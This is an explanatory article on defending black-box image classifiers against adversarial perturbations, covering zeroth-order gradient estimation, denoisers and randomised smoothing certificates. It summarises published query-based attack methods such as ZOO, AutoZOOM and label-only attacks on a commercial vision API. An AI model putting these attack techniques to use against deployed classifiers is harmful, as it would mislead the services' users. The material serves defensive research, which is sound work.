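# Using zeroth-order optimisation to make black-box machine-learning models robust to adversarial perturbations

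## What does it mean to defend a model that can only be queried?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a machine-learning model answer wrongly. Image classifiers are the best-studied targets, and the best-known way to protect them is to retrain them. Someone who rents a classifier from another company and sees only its inputs and outputs cannot do this, but they can put their own network in front of the classifier to clean each image first. Zeroth-order (ZO) optimisation is one way to train that network. It uses only the values of a function and estimates gradients from the differences between them. The defender gets these values by querying the model, which means sending it an input and recording its prediction.

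### Small perturbations and how to measure them

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard example of an adversarial perturbation. The image classifier GoogLeNet labelled a photograph of a panda "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Shifting every pixel value up or down by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label to "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a human sees no difference between the two pictures.

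The direction of each shift came from the network itself. If $J(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss of a model with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$, the perturbation was

$$\eta = \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big),$$

so that every pixel value moved by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in whichever direction raised the loss. Goodfellow and his co-authors explain the size of the effect by simple addition. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs, with weights of average magnitude $m$. Moving each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. No single input has moved by more than $\epsilon$, yet the total grows with $n$, and an image has a great many inputs.

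A claim to have defended a model against small perturbations must define "small". The usual definition fixes a norm and a budget $\epsilon$ and allows the attacker any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, so the permitted inputs fill a ball around the original image. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, the budget caps the change to each pixel value separately. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, it caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, which the attacker may concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many.

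Budgets in $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ are easy to mix up because researchers often write both as fractions of 255. An image from CIFAR-10, a common test set of small colour pictures, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 lets the attacker change one of those numbers by 0.5, or all of them by about 0.009, which is a little over 2/255. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all of them by 8/255 at once, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.7. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tests input-cleaning networks for AI agents that read web pages, treats an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 as imperceptible and one of 64/255 as perceptible. An $\ell_2$ budget of 64/255 would allow only a far fainter change than either.

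Norm balls are a crude model of real attackers. Someone disguising malware, for example, does not care how much the file changes as long as the program still works. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the norm-bounded setting highly limited for similar reasons, but keeps it as a minimum test. A model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. Passing the test does not guarantee that the model is robust to perturbations outside the ball.

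### Two meanings of "black box"

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, can do and knows. "Black box" usually describes the attacker's knowledge. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker can submit queries but otherwise knows little or nothing about it. Gray-box attacks fall in between. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same categories for language models and lists the number of queries an attacker may send as a further constraint.

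Much current defensive work uses "black-box" to describe the attacker's access to the model. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) and *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) both concern attackers who look for a perturbation by querying the model and reading the scores it returns. The defender, who is trying to hinder this search, may own the model outright.

The term can also describe the defender's access to the model, and ZO defences address this case. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the provider of a prediction service, who can compute gradients through the classifier, from a user, who cannot. The attacker's knowledge is a separate matter. In *Privacy-preserving Universal Adversarial Defense for Black-box Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), the defender can only query the model, while the attacker knows its structure,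 parameters and training data and can redesign the attack after studying the defence.

It is prudent for a defender who can only query a model to assume that the attacker knows more about it, because the attacker may have stolen the weights or worked out which published model a service runs on. Carlini and his co-authors also hold defenders to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography under which one assumes that the adversary knows how the defence works.

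### The problem and who has it

In *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022) consider a defender who can submit inputs $x$ to a fixed model $f$ and receive its predictions, but does not know its architecture or parameters. Using only these queries, the defender must find a defensive operation $\mathcal{R}$ such that the robustified model $\mathcal{R}(f)$ withstands norm-bounded attacks. The model $f$ need not be a classifier; they also treat networks that reconstruct an image from incomplete measurements.

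Zhang and colleagues present their work as the first on defence by queries alone. Salman and his co-authors had already defended classifiers whose internals they could not access, but they trained against surrogate models, which are accessible stand-ins for the hidden one. Zhang and colleagues object that choosing a surrogate requires some knowledge of the hidden model's type and function, which the defender may lack in a field such as medicine.

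The formulation doesn't specify what a query returns. Some services return a score for every class, and others return only the predicted label. This matters a great deal for a method that relies on differences between outputs, because a tiny change to the input usually shifts the scores slightly but leaves the label unchanged.

The most obvious person who can only query the model they want to defend is the customer of a prediction service. Salman and his co-authors tried their defence on the image-classification services of Azure, Google, AWS and ClarifAI, which they could only query. Customers have the same difficulty with backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. *BDFirewall* (2025) notes that customers can't use defences that inspect the model, because the model belongs to the provider. It also cleans the input, and it allows for the possibility that the provider planted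 the backdoor deliberately.

An owner may also have a good reason to refuse access. Zhang et al. mention model inversion, in which someone with a model's details recovers parts of its training data. For a model trained on patients' scans, that would be a serious leak, so the owner might reasonably give an outside firm hired to harden the model only query access. *DeepZero* (2023), a later work on training networks by ZO optimisation, describes the problem as one that arises when the owner will not share the model's details with the defender.

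Another reason not to retrain models is that there may be too many of them. Researchers have built large collections of models for different diseases from hundreds of neuroimaging datasets, and Zhang and her co-authors argue that robustly retraining every one is impractical. A hospital that runs diagnostic models from many vendors would have no right to alter them, and too many to alter even if it did. The argument from numbers is weaker than the argument from access, though, because training a separate cleaning network for each model also takes resources, and how much depends on how many queries the training needs.

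### Changing the model or shielding it

Zhang and her co-authors sort defensive operations into two kinds. One changes the model's weights, most prominently through adversarial training, in which the model learns from adversarial examples generated during training. According to them, this kind has produced the most robust models, but a defender who can only query the model cannot use it because it requires access to the weights.

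The other kind leaves $f$ alone and places a component in front of it:

$$\mathcal{R}(f(x)) = f(D_\theta(x)).$$

Here $D_\theta$ is a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise from its input, and its parameters $\theta$ belong to the defender. The classifier's owner only has to answer queries. To train the denoiser so that the classifier still recognises its output, the defender needs the gradient of $f$ with respect to its input. The defender cannot get this gradient from a black-box model and so has to estimate it.

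Input cleaning has a poor record as a standalone defence. Salman and his co-authors describe several early schemes that transformed images to remove adversarial perturbations but were soon broken by more sophisticated attacks. NIST names three classes of defence that have proved resilient: adversarial training, formal verification and randomised smoothing. Adversarial training changes the model's weights, and formal verification requires access to them. Randomised smoothing can work without that access, because it takes a majority vote over the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the input, which gives a provable radius of robustness. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so the denoiser must remove the random noise that the defender added. This is a more modest and much better-understood task than removing a perturbation designed by an adversary, as the earlier schemes tried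 to do.

### Three kinds of accuracy

Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. It measures what the defence costs when nobody is attacking.

Accuracy under attack is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack, with a particular budget, has perturbed them. A defender would like to know the accuracy under the worst perturbation the budget allows, but ordinary testing is bad at finding worst cases. Carlini et al. calculate that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has just under a 0.1% chance of showing that failure in a million of them. An attack searches for the failure deliberately, but it can also miss. For a fixed model and budget, accuracy under any given attack is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a better attack lowers that bound.

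Lin and colleagues give a recent example of how far a defence's measured accuracy can fall under a stronger attack. One of the defences they tested was to compress photographs as low-quality JPEGs before passing them to an agent that answers questions about them. The agent kept 70.6% accuracy against one collection of perturbations. When they added one more perturbation per image, optimised to survive a wider range of compression levels, accuracy with the same defence fell to 58.5%.

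Certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's accuracy under worst-case perturbations. For each test input, a certification procedure such as randomised smoothing computes a radius within which it can prove that the prediction stays the same. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly and whose certified radius exceeds $r$. At $r = 0$ it equals the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier, and it can only fall as $r$ grows. In one of their comparisons on CIFAR-10, Zhang and her co-authors tested a classifier whose weights had been trained for smoothing, an advantage that a query-only defender lacks. Even with this advantage, certified accuracy fell quickly, from 76.44% at radius zero to 60.64% at an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.25, 41.19% at 0.5 and 21.11% at 0.75.

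A certificate holds whatever the attacker knows, because it covers every perturbation in the ball, but it is proved for a particular norm. Li and colleagues criticise the defence of Zhang and her co-authors because its certificates are for $\ell_2$, while $\ell_\infty$ attacks are common. The criticism is slightly overstated, since an $\ell_2$ certificate of radius $r$ also covers every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation up to $r/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of values in the image. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 therefore protects against $\ell_\infty$ perturbations up to roughly 2/255. However, attacks commonly use an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, for which the certificate gives no guarantee.

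### Zeroth-order methods began as attacks

Optimising through a black box entered this field as a method of attack. In *ZOO*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked classifiers using only their confidence scores, with no access to their internals. Earlier attackers had trained a substitute model, attacked that, and hoped the result would also fool the target. Chen and colleagues instead estimated the target's gradient directly, by nudging a pixel value up and down and comparing the scores. When any wrong label would do, their attack succeeded on every image they tried from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best substitute-based attack in their comparison succeeded on 76.1% of CIFAR-10 images and 40.6% of MNIST images.

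Larger images require many more evaluations. The Inception-v3 classifier takes an input of 299 × 299 pixels in three colours, or 268,203 numbers. Estimating a full gradient takes two evaluations per number, or 536,406 in total. The attack therefore updated only 128 values at a time and searched over a coarser $32 \times 32$ grid of changes. With these two reductions, it fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of 150 images, taking about 20 minutes per image.

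*AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting and colleagues, 2019) estimated gradients along random directions instead of one coordinate at a time, and used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, to search in a space of fewer dimensions. This cut the average number of queries by at least 93% compared with ZOO on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the much larger photographs of ImageNet. In 2025 NIST described ZO optimisation as a popular method for attackers who can see a model's scores, and reported that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

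Attacker and defender both estimate gradients from queries, but the defender has to do so for longer. The attacker adjusts one image and can stop at the first success, which often needs only a rough gradient. The defender trains a denoiser that has to work on unseen images, and needs fresh gradient estimates throughout training. Zhang and her co-authors nevertheless took a central part of their design from the attack literature. They credit AutoZOOM as the inspiration for adding an autoencoder to the defence, and two of them, Sijia Liu and Jinfeng Yi, had co-written the AutoZOOM paper.

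## How can a gradient be estimated from predictions alone?

Gradient descent trains a denoiser by shifting its parameters slightly after each batch of images, in the direction that lowers a loss. When the loss depends on a black-box model's predictions, the defender has to estimate that direction by changing the model's input slightly, querying the model again and measuring how much the loss changes.

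### From one difference to a whole gradient

Let $\ell(w)$ be a loss that the defender can evaluate but not differentiate, where $w$ is a vector of $d$ numbers. In the defence, $w$ is the image sent to the black-box model, and each evaluation of $\ell$ takes one query. Taylor's theorem describes what happens when $w$ moves a small distance $\mu$ along a direction $u$. Subtracting $\ell(w)$ from the result and dividing by $\mu$ gives the finite difference

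$$\frac{\ell(w+\mu u)-\ell(w)}{\mu} = u^\top \nabla \ell(w) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,u^\top \nabla^2 \ell(w)\,u + \dots$$

The first term on the right is the slope of the loss along $u$, and the remaining terms vanish as the step size $\mu$, known as the smoothing parameter, shrinks. Two queries therefore estimate the slope in one direction, but the gradient has $d$ components.

A coordinate-wise gradient estimate (CGE) measures the components one at a time:

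$$\hat\nabla \ell(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\ell(w+\mu e_i)-\ell(w)}{\mu}\, e_i ,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. All the differences share the value $\ell(w)$, but each component needs its own shifted input, so CGE takes $d$ queries on top of the one at $w$. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is 3,072 extra queries for one gradient.

A randomised gradient estimate (RGE) uses $q$ random directions, and the defender chooses $q$. Zhang and colleagues write it as

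$$\hat\nabla \ell(w) = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q} \frac{d}{\mu}\big(\ell(w+\mu u_i)-\ell(w)\big)\,u_i ,$$

where the $u_i$ are independent vectors of length 1, uniformly distributed over the sphere. Each direction counts in proportion to the slope along it. The factor $d$ is there because a random unit vector captures, on average, only a fraction $1/d$ of the gradient.

Other papers leave this factor out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning*, explain that the right factor is $d$ for directions on the unit sphere and 1 for directions from a standard Gaussian distribution. *DeepZero* uses the Gaussian version. A Gaussian vector in $d$ dimensions has a length of about $\sqrt d$, which makes up for the missing factor. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same $\mu$ therefore produces a step about 55 times longer than with a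 sphere direction. Combining sphere directions with the Gaussian formula would make the estimates $d$ times too small. If a model were trained on the sum of this loss and another whose gradient was known exactly, the estimated part would have almost no influence.

### A worked example

For example, the loss $\ell(w) = w_1^2 + 3w_2$ has value 7 and true gradient $(2, 3)$ at the point $(1, 2)$. With $\mu = 0.01$, CGE uses the first two rows of this table, and RGE uses one or both of the other two.

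| Direction | Loss after the step | Change divided by $\mu$ | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 7.0201 | 2.01 | $(2.01, 0)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | 7.0300 | 3.00 | $(0, 3.00)$ |
| $(0.6, 0.8)$ | 7.0360 | 3.60 | $(4.32, 5.77)$ |
| $(0.8, -0.6)$ | 6.9981 | −0.19 | $(-0.31, 0.23)$ |

CGE's two contributions sum to $(2.01, 3)$, which is almost exactly the true gradient. RGE with the single direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ gives about $(4.32, 5.77)$, which is twice as long as the true gradient. Adding the direction $(0.8, -0.6)$ and averaging brings the estimate to about $(2.01, 3.00)$. The average is this accurate because the two directions are orthogonal. If the second had been close to the first, the average would still have been near $(4.32, 5.77)$.

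Subtracting the starting value $\ell(w)$ is worth the extra query. The primer by Liu and colleagues also describes a one-point estimate that omits this subtraction and has the same average. In this example, however, a one-point estimate along $(0.6, 0.8)$ would be about $(844, 1126)$. Errors this large cancel only over very many draws, so one-point estimates are uncommon in practice.

### Bias and the choice of step size

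CGE's estimate was off by 0.01 in the first component because the loss curves in that direction. The estimate was exact in the second component, where the loss is a straight line. The error in the first component comes from $\mu$ and is called bias because repeating the estimate does not remove it. A two-sided difference, $[\ell(w+\mu u)-\ell(w-\mu u)]/2\mu$, cancels the curvature term and would give exactly 2 for that component, but CGE would then need $2d$ queries instead of $d+1$.

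The average of RGE over all possible directions is the exact gradient of a slightly blurred loss, $\ell_\mu(w) = \mathbb{E}[\ell(w+\mu v)]$. For sphere directions, $v$ is a random point inside the unit ball. The bias of RGE for the original loss is therefore the difference between the gradients of the blurred and original losses.

A smaller $\mu$ reduces the bias, but it also magnifies any error in the outputs. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, suppose that every function value may be wrong by up to $\epsilon_f$ and that the gradient changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. They bound the error of one-sided CGE by

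$$\frac{\sqrt d\, L\mu}{2} + \frac{2\sqrt d\,\epsilon_f}{\mu},$$

which is smallest at $\mu = 2\sqrt{\epsilon_f/L}$. Zhang and her co-authors used $\mu = 0.005$. If a service rounded its outputs so coarsely that each loss value could be off by 0.005, rounding alone could shift every estimated component by up to 2. With errors of at most 0.0000005, the shift would be no more than 0.0002.

Rounding the input can also be a problem. A sphere direction spreads the 0.005 over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, so a typical value changes by only about 0.00009. Neighbouring values in an 8-bit image are 0.0039 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so a service that accepts only 8-bit images would lose nearly all of the change RGE makes to the input. CGE is less affected because it puts the whole 0.005 into one value.

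### Variance and the problem of dimension

RGE has a second source of error, its variance, which measures how far estimates from different random directions scatter around their average. CGE always uses the same directions, so it has no variance of this kind. *Zeroth-Order Stochastic Variance Reduction for Nonconvex Optimization* (Liu, Kailkhura and colleagues, 2018) bounds CGE's squared error by a quantity that depends only on $\mu$, $d$ and the smoothness of the loss. The paper's bounds for random directions contain a further term, proportional to the squared length of the gradient, that doesn't shrink with $\mu$.

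Ma and Huang (2025), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Optimization*, calculate this term for very small $\mu$. With one sphere direction, the expected squared error is $(d-1)\|\nabla\ell\|^2$. They also prove that no other distribution of directions gives a smaller error if the estimate must be right on average. Gaussian directions give a slightly larger error of $(d+1)\|\nabla\ell\|^2$. In the worked example, $d = 2$ and $\|\nabla\ell\|^2 = 13$, so the expected squared error with one sphere direction is 13. The single-direction estimate had a squared error of 13.05.

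Averaging over $q$ independent directions divides the squared error by $q$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\nabla\ell-\nabla\ell\|^2 \approx \frac{d-1}{q}\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2 .$$

This is why papers describe the variance of RGE as of order $d/q$. Zhang and her co-authors first tried RGE on CIFAR-10 with up to 192 directions. With $d = 3072$ and $q = 192$, the ratio is 16, so the error is typically four times as long as the gradient, and the estimate points about 76 degrees away from the true gradient.

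Such an estimate is still somewhat useful, because a small step against it lowers the loss on average. But Berahas and colleagues note that methods using only two evaluations per step need steps about $d$ times smaller, and so about $d$ times as many of them, which cancels the reduction in evaluations per step. The denoiser that Zhang and colleagues trained with these estimates performed far worse than one trained with true gradients.

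Using more random directions reduces the error but takes many queries. By the formula above, bringing the typical error down to half the gradient's length takes about $4d$ directions, or more than 12,000 queries for one CIFAR-10 image. CGE needs only 3,072 and has no error from random directions. Berahas and colleagues likewise conclude that the number of random directions needed to match CGE's accuracy grows at least in proportion to $d$. *DeepZero* directly compares small image classifiers of various sizes trained with CGE or RGE, using equal numbers of queries. Those trained with CGE were nearly as accurate as those trained with true gradients, while those trained with RGE did significantly worse.

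RGE does badly at $q = d$ because independently drawn directions overlap, so some parts of the space get measured several times and others hardly at all. Feng and Wang (2022), in *Stochastic Zeroth Order Gradient and Hessian Estimators*, instead draw $k$ random directions that are orthogonal to one another. For small steps this reduces the variance to $(d/k - 1)\|\nabla\ell\|^2$, which is zero when $k = d$. On a test function in 500 dimensions, with a step of 0.01, a full orthogonal set was about 130 times more accurate than measuring along the coordinates. Orthogonality helps little when there are few directions, because so few random directions hardly overlap in a large space. With 192 directions in 3,072 dimensions, it lowers the ratio of the variance to $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$ only from 16 to 15.

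The defender therefore needs either about $d$ queries per gradient or a smaller $d$. Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend reducing $d$ by sampling random directions only from an $r$-dimensional subspace, where $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The variance then grows with $r$, but the method loses any part of the gradient outside the subspace, so it works well only when most of the gradient lies inside. The autoencoder that Zhang and her co-authors added to their defence also reduces the dimension.

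*Position* also describes images as having few enough dimensions to avoid most of these difficulties, and cites attacks as evidence. That holds better for attacks than for training a denoiser. When Zhang and her co-authors trained one, 3,072 dimensions were already too many for RGE at the query counts they tried.

### Splitting the gradient between the model and the denoiser

A denoiser usually has many more parameters than an image has pixel values. Estimating the gradient with respect to the parameters directly would therefore make the problem of dimension much worse. The chain rule avoids this. Let $z = D_\theta(x+\delta)$ be the denoised image, where $x$ is a clean training image and $\delta$ is the noise that the defender has added to it. Let $\ell(z)$ be the stability loss, which penalises the black-box model for answering differently on $z$ and on $x$. Then

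$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_z\, \ell(z).$$

The first factor describes how the denoised image changes with the denoiser's parameters. The defender can compute it exactly with backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing gradients through a network. Only $\nabla_z\,\ell(z)$, the gradient at the black-box model's input, must be estimated. This gradient has the same $d$ dimensions as the image, however many parameters the denoiser has.

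The matrix $\partial z/\partial\theta$, called the Jacobian, has one entry for every pairing of a pixel value with a parameter. For a denoiser with 500,000 parameters and a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 1.5 billion entries. Zhang and colleagues avoid storing it. They first compute the estimate $a \approx \nabla_z\,\ell(z)$ from queries and then treat it as a list of constants. Next, they multiply each pixel value of $z$ by the matching entry of $a$ and add up the products, which gives the single number $a^\top z$. Its gradient is

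$$\nabla_\theta\,(a^\top z) = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} a ,$$

which is exactly the product they need. Backpropagation is designed to differentiate one number with respect to many parameters, so this takes a single ordinary pass through the denoiser.

In the worked example, the trick gives close to the right derivative. Suppose a denoiser has one parameter $\theta$ and outputs $z = (\theta, 2\theta)$, which is the point $(1, 2)$ at $\theta = 1$. CGE gives $a = (2.01, 3)$, so $a^\top z = 2.01\theta + 6\theta = 8.01\theta$, whose derivative is 8.01. Differentiating the loss $\theta^2 + 6\theta$ directly gives 8 at $\theta = 1$.

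The model's prediction on the clean image $x$ never changes, so the defender can query the model once and store the result. But the estimate $a$ must be recomputed after every update to the denoiser, because each update changes $z$.

### When the service returns only a label

Finite differences fail when a service returns only its top label, because a small change to the input rarely changes that label. *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) illustrates this with a small three-layer network. The loss is continuous when computed from the network's scores, but when computed from the top label it is constant within regions and jumps at their boundaries. A finite difference within a region is therefore zero. Across a boundary it is huge but a poor estimate of the slope, because its size depends on the step size $\mu$. A jump of 1 in the loss divided by $\mu = 0.005$ gives 200, and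 halving $\mu$ would double it.

The defence of Zhang and colleagues needs scores for this reason. Its stability loss is a cross-entropy, which measures how much score the model gives to the answer it should give. A label would be enough for the clean image, but the loss needs scores for the denoised image and its shifted copies. They did not test the defence with labels alone. The image-reconstruction networks they used don't have this problem because they output continuous pixel values.

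Some services return scores for only their top few classes. Google Cloud Vision did this when Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked it in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, and the scores did not add up to one. Finite differences of a class's score still work as long as the class stays on the list.

When a service returns labels without scores, Ilyas and his co-authors construct a score from the labels. They make many copies of the image, add a little random noise to each, and query the service with every copy. If the service returns only the top label, the score is in effect the share of copies that receive the label of interest. This share changes gradually as the image approaches a decision boundary, so finite differences can measure its slope.

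Estimating each score took 50 queries, one for each noisy copy of the image. With labels alone, the attack on an ImageNet classifier needed a median of 2.7 million queries. When the classifier also revealed the score of its top label, the median was 49,624, about 54 times lower. A defender using the same method with CGE on CIFAR-10 would need more than 150,000 queries to estimate the gradient for one image.

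The reconstructed score is also imprecise. A share based on 50 copies has a standard error of up to 0.07, which is large compared with the change that a small step produces, and dividing by $\mu$ magnifies this error. A larger $\mu$ magnifies it less but increases the bias. Using more copies also reduces the error, but making it ten times smaller takes 100 times as many. The noise has to be strong enough to push some copies across the boundary, because otherwise every copy gets the same label and a small step doesn't change the share.

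Distances to the decision boundaries can also replace scores. *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (2021) uses them to train a copy of a model that returns only labels. The farther an image is from the boundary with another class, the lower the score the method gives that class. Unlike a label, a distance changes even when the image changes only slightly. But finding a boundary from labels alone takes a series of queries, and the method needs a separate distance for each of the other classes.

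## How can a fixed classifier be given a provable guarantee?

Labels alone are enough to certify the finished defence, though they are a poor signal for training a denoiser. Randomised smoothing counts the labels that a classifier gives to noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee that later work relies on. Their proof makes no assumptions about the classifier's architecture or training, so it also applies to a classifier that the defender can only query.

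### Voting over noisy copies

Let $f$ be a classifier that returns a label. The defender chooses a noise level $\sigma$ and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every value in the image $x$. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the label that $f$ is most likely to give to such a noisy copy:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\delta)=c\big], \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

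Call the most likely label $A$ and its probability $p_A$, and let $p_B$ be the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and his co-authors proved that $g$ also returns $A$ for every image whose $\ell_2$ distance from $x$ is less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. It is 0 for $p = 0.5$, about 1.28 for $p = 0.90$ and about 2.33 for $p = 0.99$.

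In practice the defender measures only $p_A$ and sets $p_B = 1 - p_A$, the largest value it could have. This can understate the radius but never overstate it. Because $\Phi^{-1}(1-p) = -\Phi^{-1}(p)$, the formula simplifies to $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the radius is about 0.32 for a label that wins 90% of the votes and about 0.58 for one that wins 99%.

Doubling $\sigma$ would double both radii if the vote shares stayed the same. They usually fall, however, because noisier images are harder to recognise.

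### Why no attack inside the radius succeeds

An attacker adds a perturbation $\eta$ to the image before the defender adds the noise, so the cloud of noisy copies moves by $\eta$ and keeps its shape. The cloud has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.25$ in any one direction, so a perturbation of length 0.2 moves it by less than one standard deviation.

The old and new clouds then overlap by about 69%, so at most 31% of the votes can change. A label that had 90% of the votes keeps at least 59% and still wins. This is true however the attacker chose $\eta$ and whatever they know about $f$, because the overlap depends only on how far the cloud moved.

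The estimate of 59% is too pessimistic. A label that wins 90% of the votes must also win many of them in the region the cloud moves into. Cohen and his co-authors worked out the exact worst case. Among all classifiers that give $A$ to 90% of the noisy copies of $x$, the one most vulnerable to $\eta$ divides the space of images with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\eta$. It answers $A$ on the side where $x$ lies and something else beyond the boundary. After the perturbation, the share of votes for $A$ is

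$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\eta\|_2}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, this share is 68% for a perturbation of length 0.2. It falls to 50% at length 0.32, when the perturbed image lies on the boundary. For every other classifier with the same $p_A$, the share is at least as large, so the prediction of $g$ cannot change within that distance.

The same worst case shows that no larger radius can be proved from the vote shares alone. The classifier might be the one with the flat boundary, and a slightly longer perturbation would then change the answer. Proving a larger radius would require knowing more about $f$ than a defender with query access usually does.

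### How sampling limits the radius

Nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly for a large neural network, so the defender estimates it from a sample. Cohen and his co-authors first classify 100 noisy copies to guess which label is $A$, then classify 100,000 fresh copies and count how many receive that label. They use fresh copies because the label may have come first in the small sample partly by luck, and counting the same copies again would exaggerate its share.

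From the count, they compute a lower bound on $p_A$ that has at most a probability $\alpha$ of being too high, with $\alpha$ normally set to 0.001. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives the usual formula, known as the Clopper–Pearson bound. If $k$ of $n$ copies receive the label, the bound is

$$\underline{p_A} = \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}(\alpha;\, k,\, n-k+1),$$

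the point below which a share $\alpha$ of a particular beta distribution lies. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure returns the label with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A})$. Otherwise it abstains.

Even a unanimous vote cannot show that $p_A = 1$. If $p_A$ were $\alpha^{1/n}$, all $n$ votes would still agree with probability $\alpha$, so the lower bound can't be higher than $\alpha^{1/n}$. This puts a ceiling on the radius:

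$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

The table gives the certified radius for $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.001$.

| Noisy copies | Radius if every vote agrees | Radius if 99% of votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The ceiling rises very slowly as copies are added. Reaching a radius of 1.0 at this noise level would take about 220,000 unanimous votes, and reaching 1.25 would take about 24 million. If 1% of the votes disagree, extra copies soon stop helping, because the radius cannot exceed 0.58 even if the defender knows $p_A$ exactly. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the central limit theorem to approximate the lower bound in such cases. For $\alpha = 0.001$, this puts the bound about three standard errors below the observed share, and the standard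 error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies.

In published results, certified accuracy drops suddenly to zero beyond the ceiling. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) certified a CIFAR-10 classifier using 10,000 copies per image. With $\sigma = 0.25$, certified accuracy was 35.30% at radius 0.75 and exactly zero at radius 1.0, which is beyond the ceiling of 0.80. Raising $\sigma$ to 1.0 brought certified accuracy at radius 1.0 to 19.34% but cut standard accuracy from 86.61% to 47.98%. The defender must therefore decide which perturbation sizes matter before choosing the noise level.

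Certification is also slow. Cohen and his co-authors needed 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time to certify 50,000 such images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Prediction without a radius is much faster, since a clear majority is visible in a small sample. With 100 copies, each ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

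### Putting a denoiser in front

The guarantee holds for any classifier, but it is of little use if the classifier cannot recognise noisy images. *Black-box Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020), the first version of the paper on denoised smoothing, applied randomised smoothing to unmodified ordinary classifiers. A ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had a certified accuracy of only 4% on ImageNet at radius 0.5. On CIFAR-10, another ordinary classifier had a standard accuracy of about 10% after smoothing, no better than guessing among the ten classes.

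Ordinary classifiers fail because their training data contains no images like these noisy ones. Noise with $\sigma = 0.25$ typically changes each pixel value by a quarter of its full range. Over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has an $\ell_2$ length of about 14, and almost no noisy copy lies much closer to the original. Cohen and his co-authors point out that at moderately high noise levels, the distributions of clean and noisy images hardly overlap. Accuracy on clean images is therefore a poor guide to accuracy on noisy ones.

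Their remedy was to train the classifier on noisy images. Denoised smoothing instead puts the denoiser $D_\theta$ between the added noise and the unchanged classifier:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(D_\theta(x+\delta))=c\big].$$

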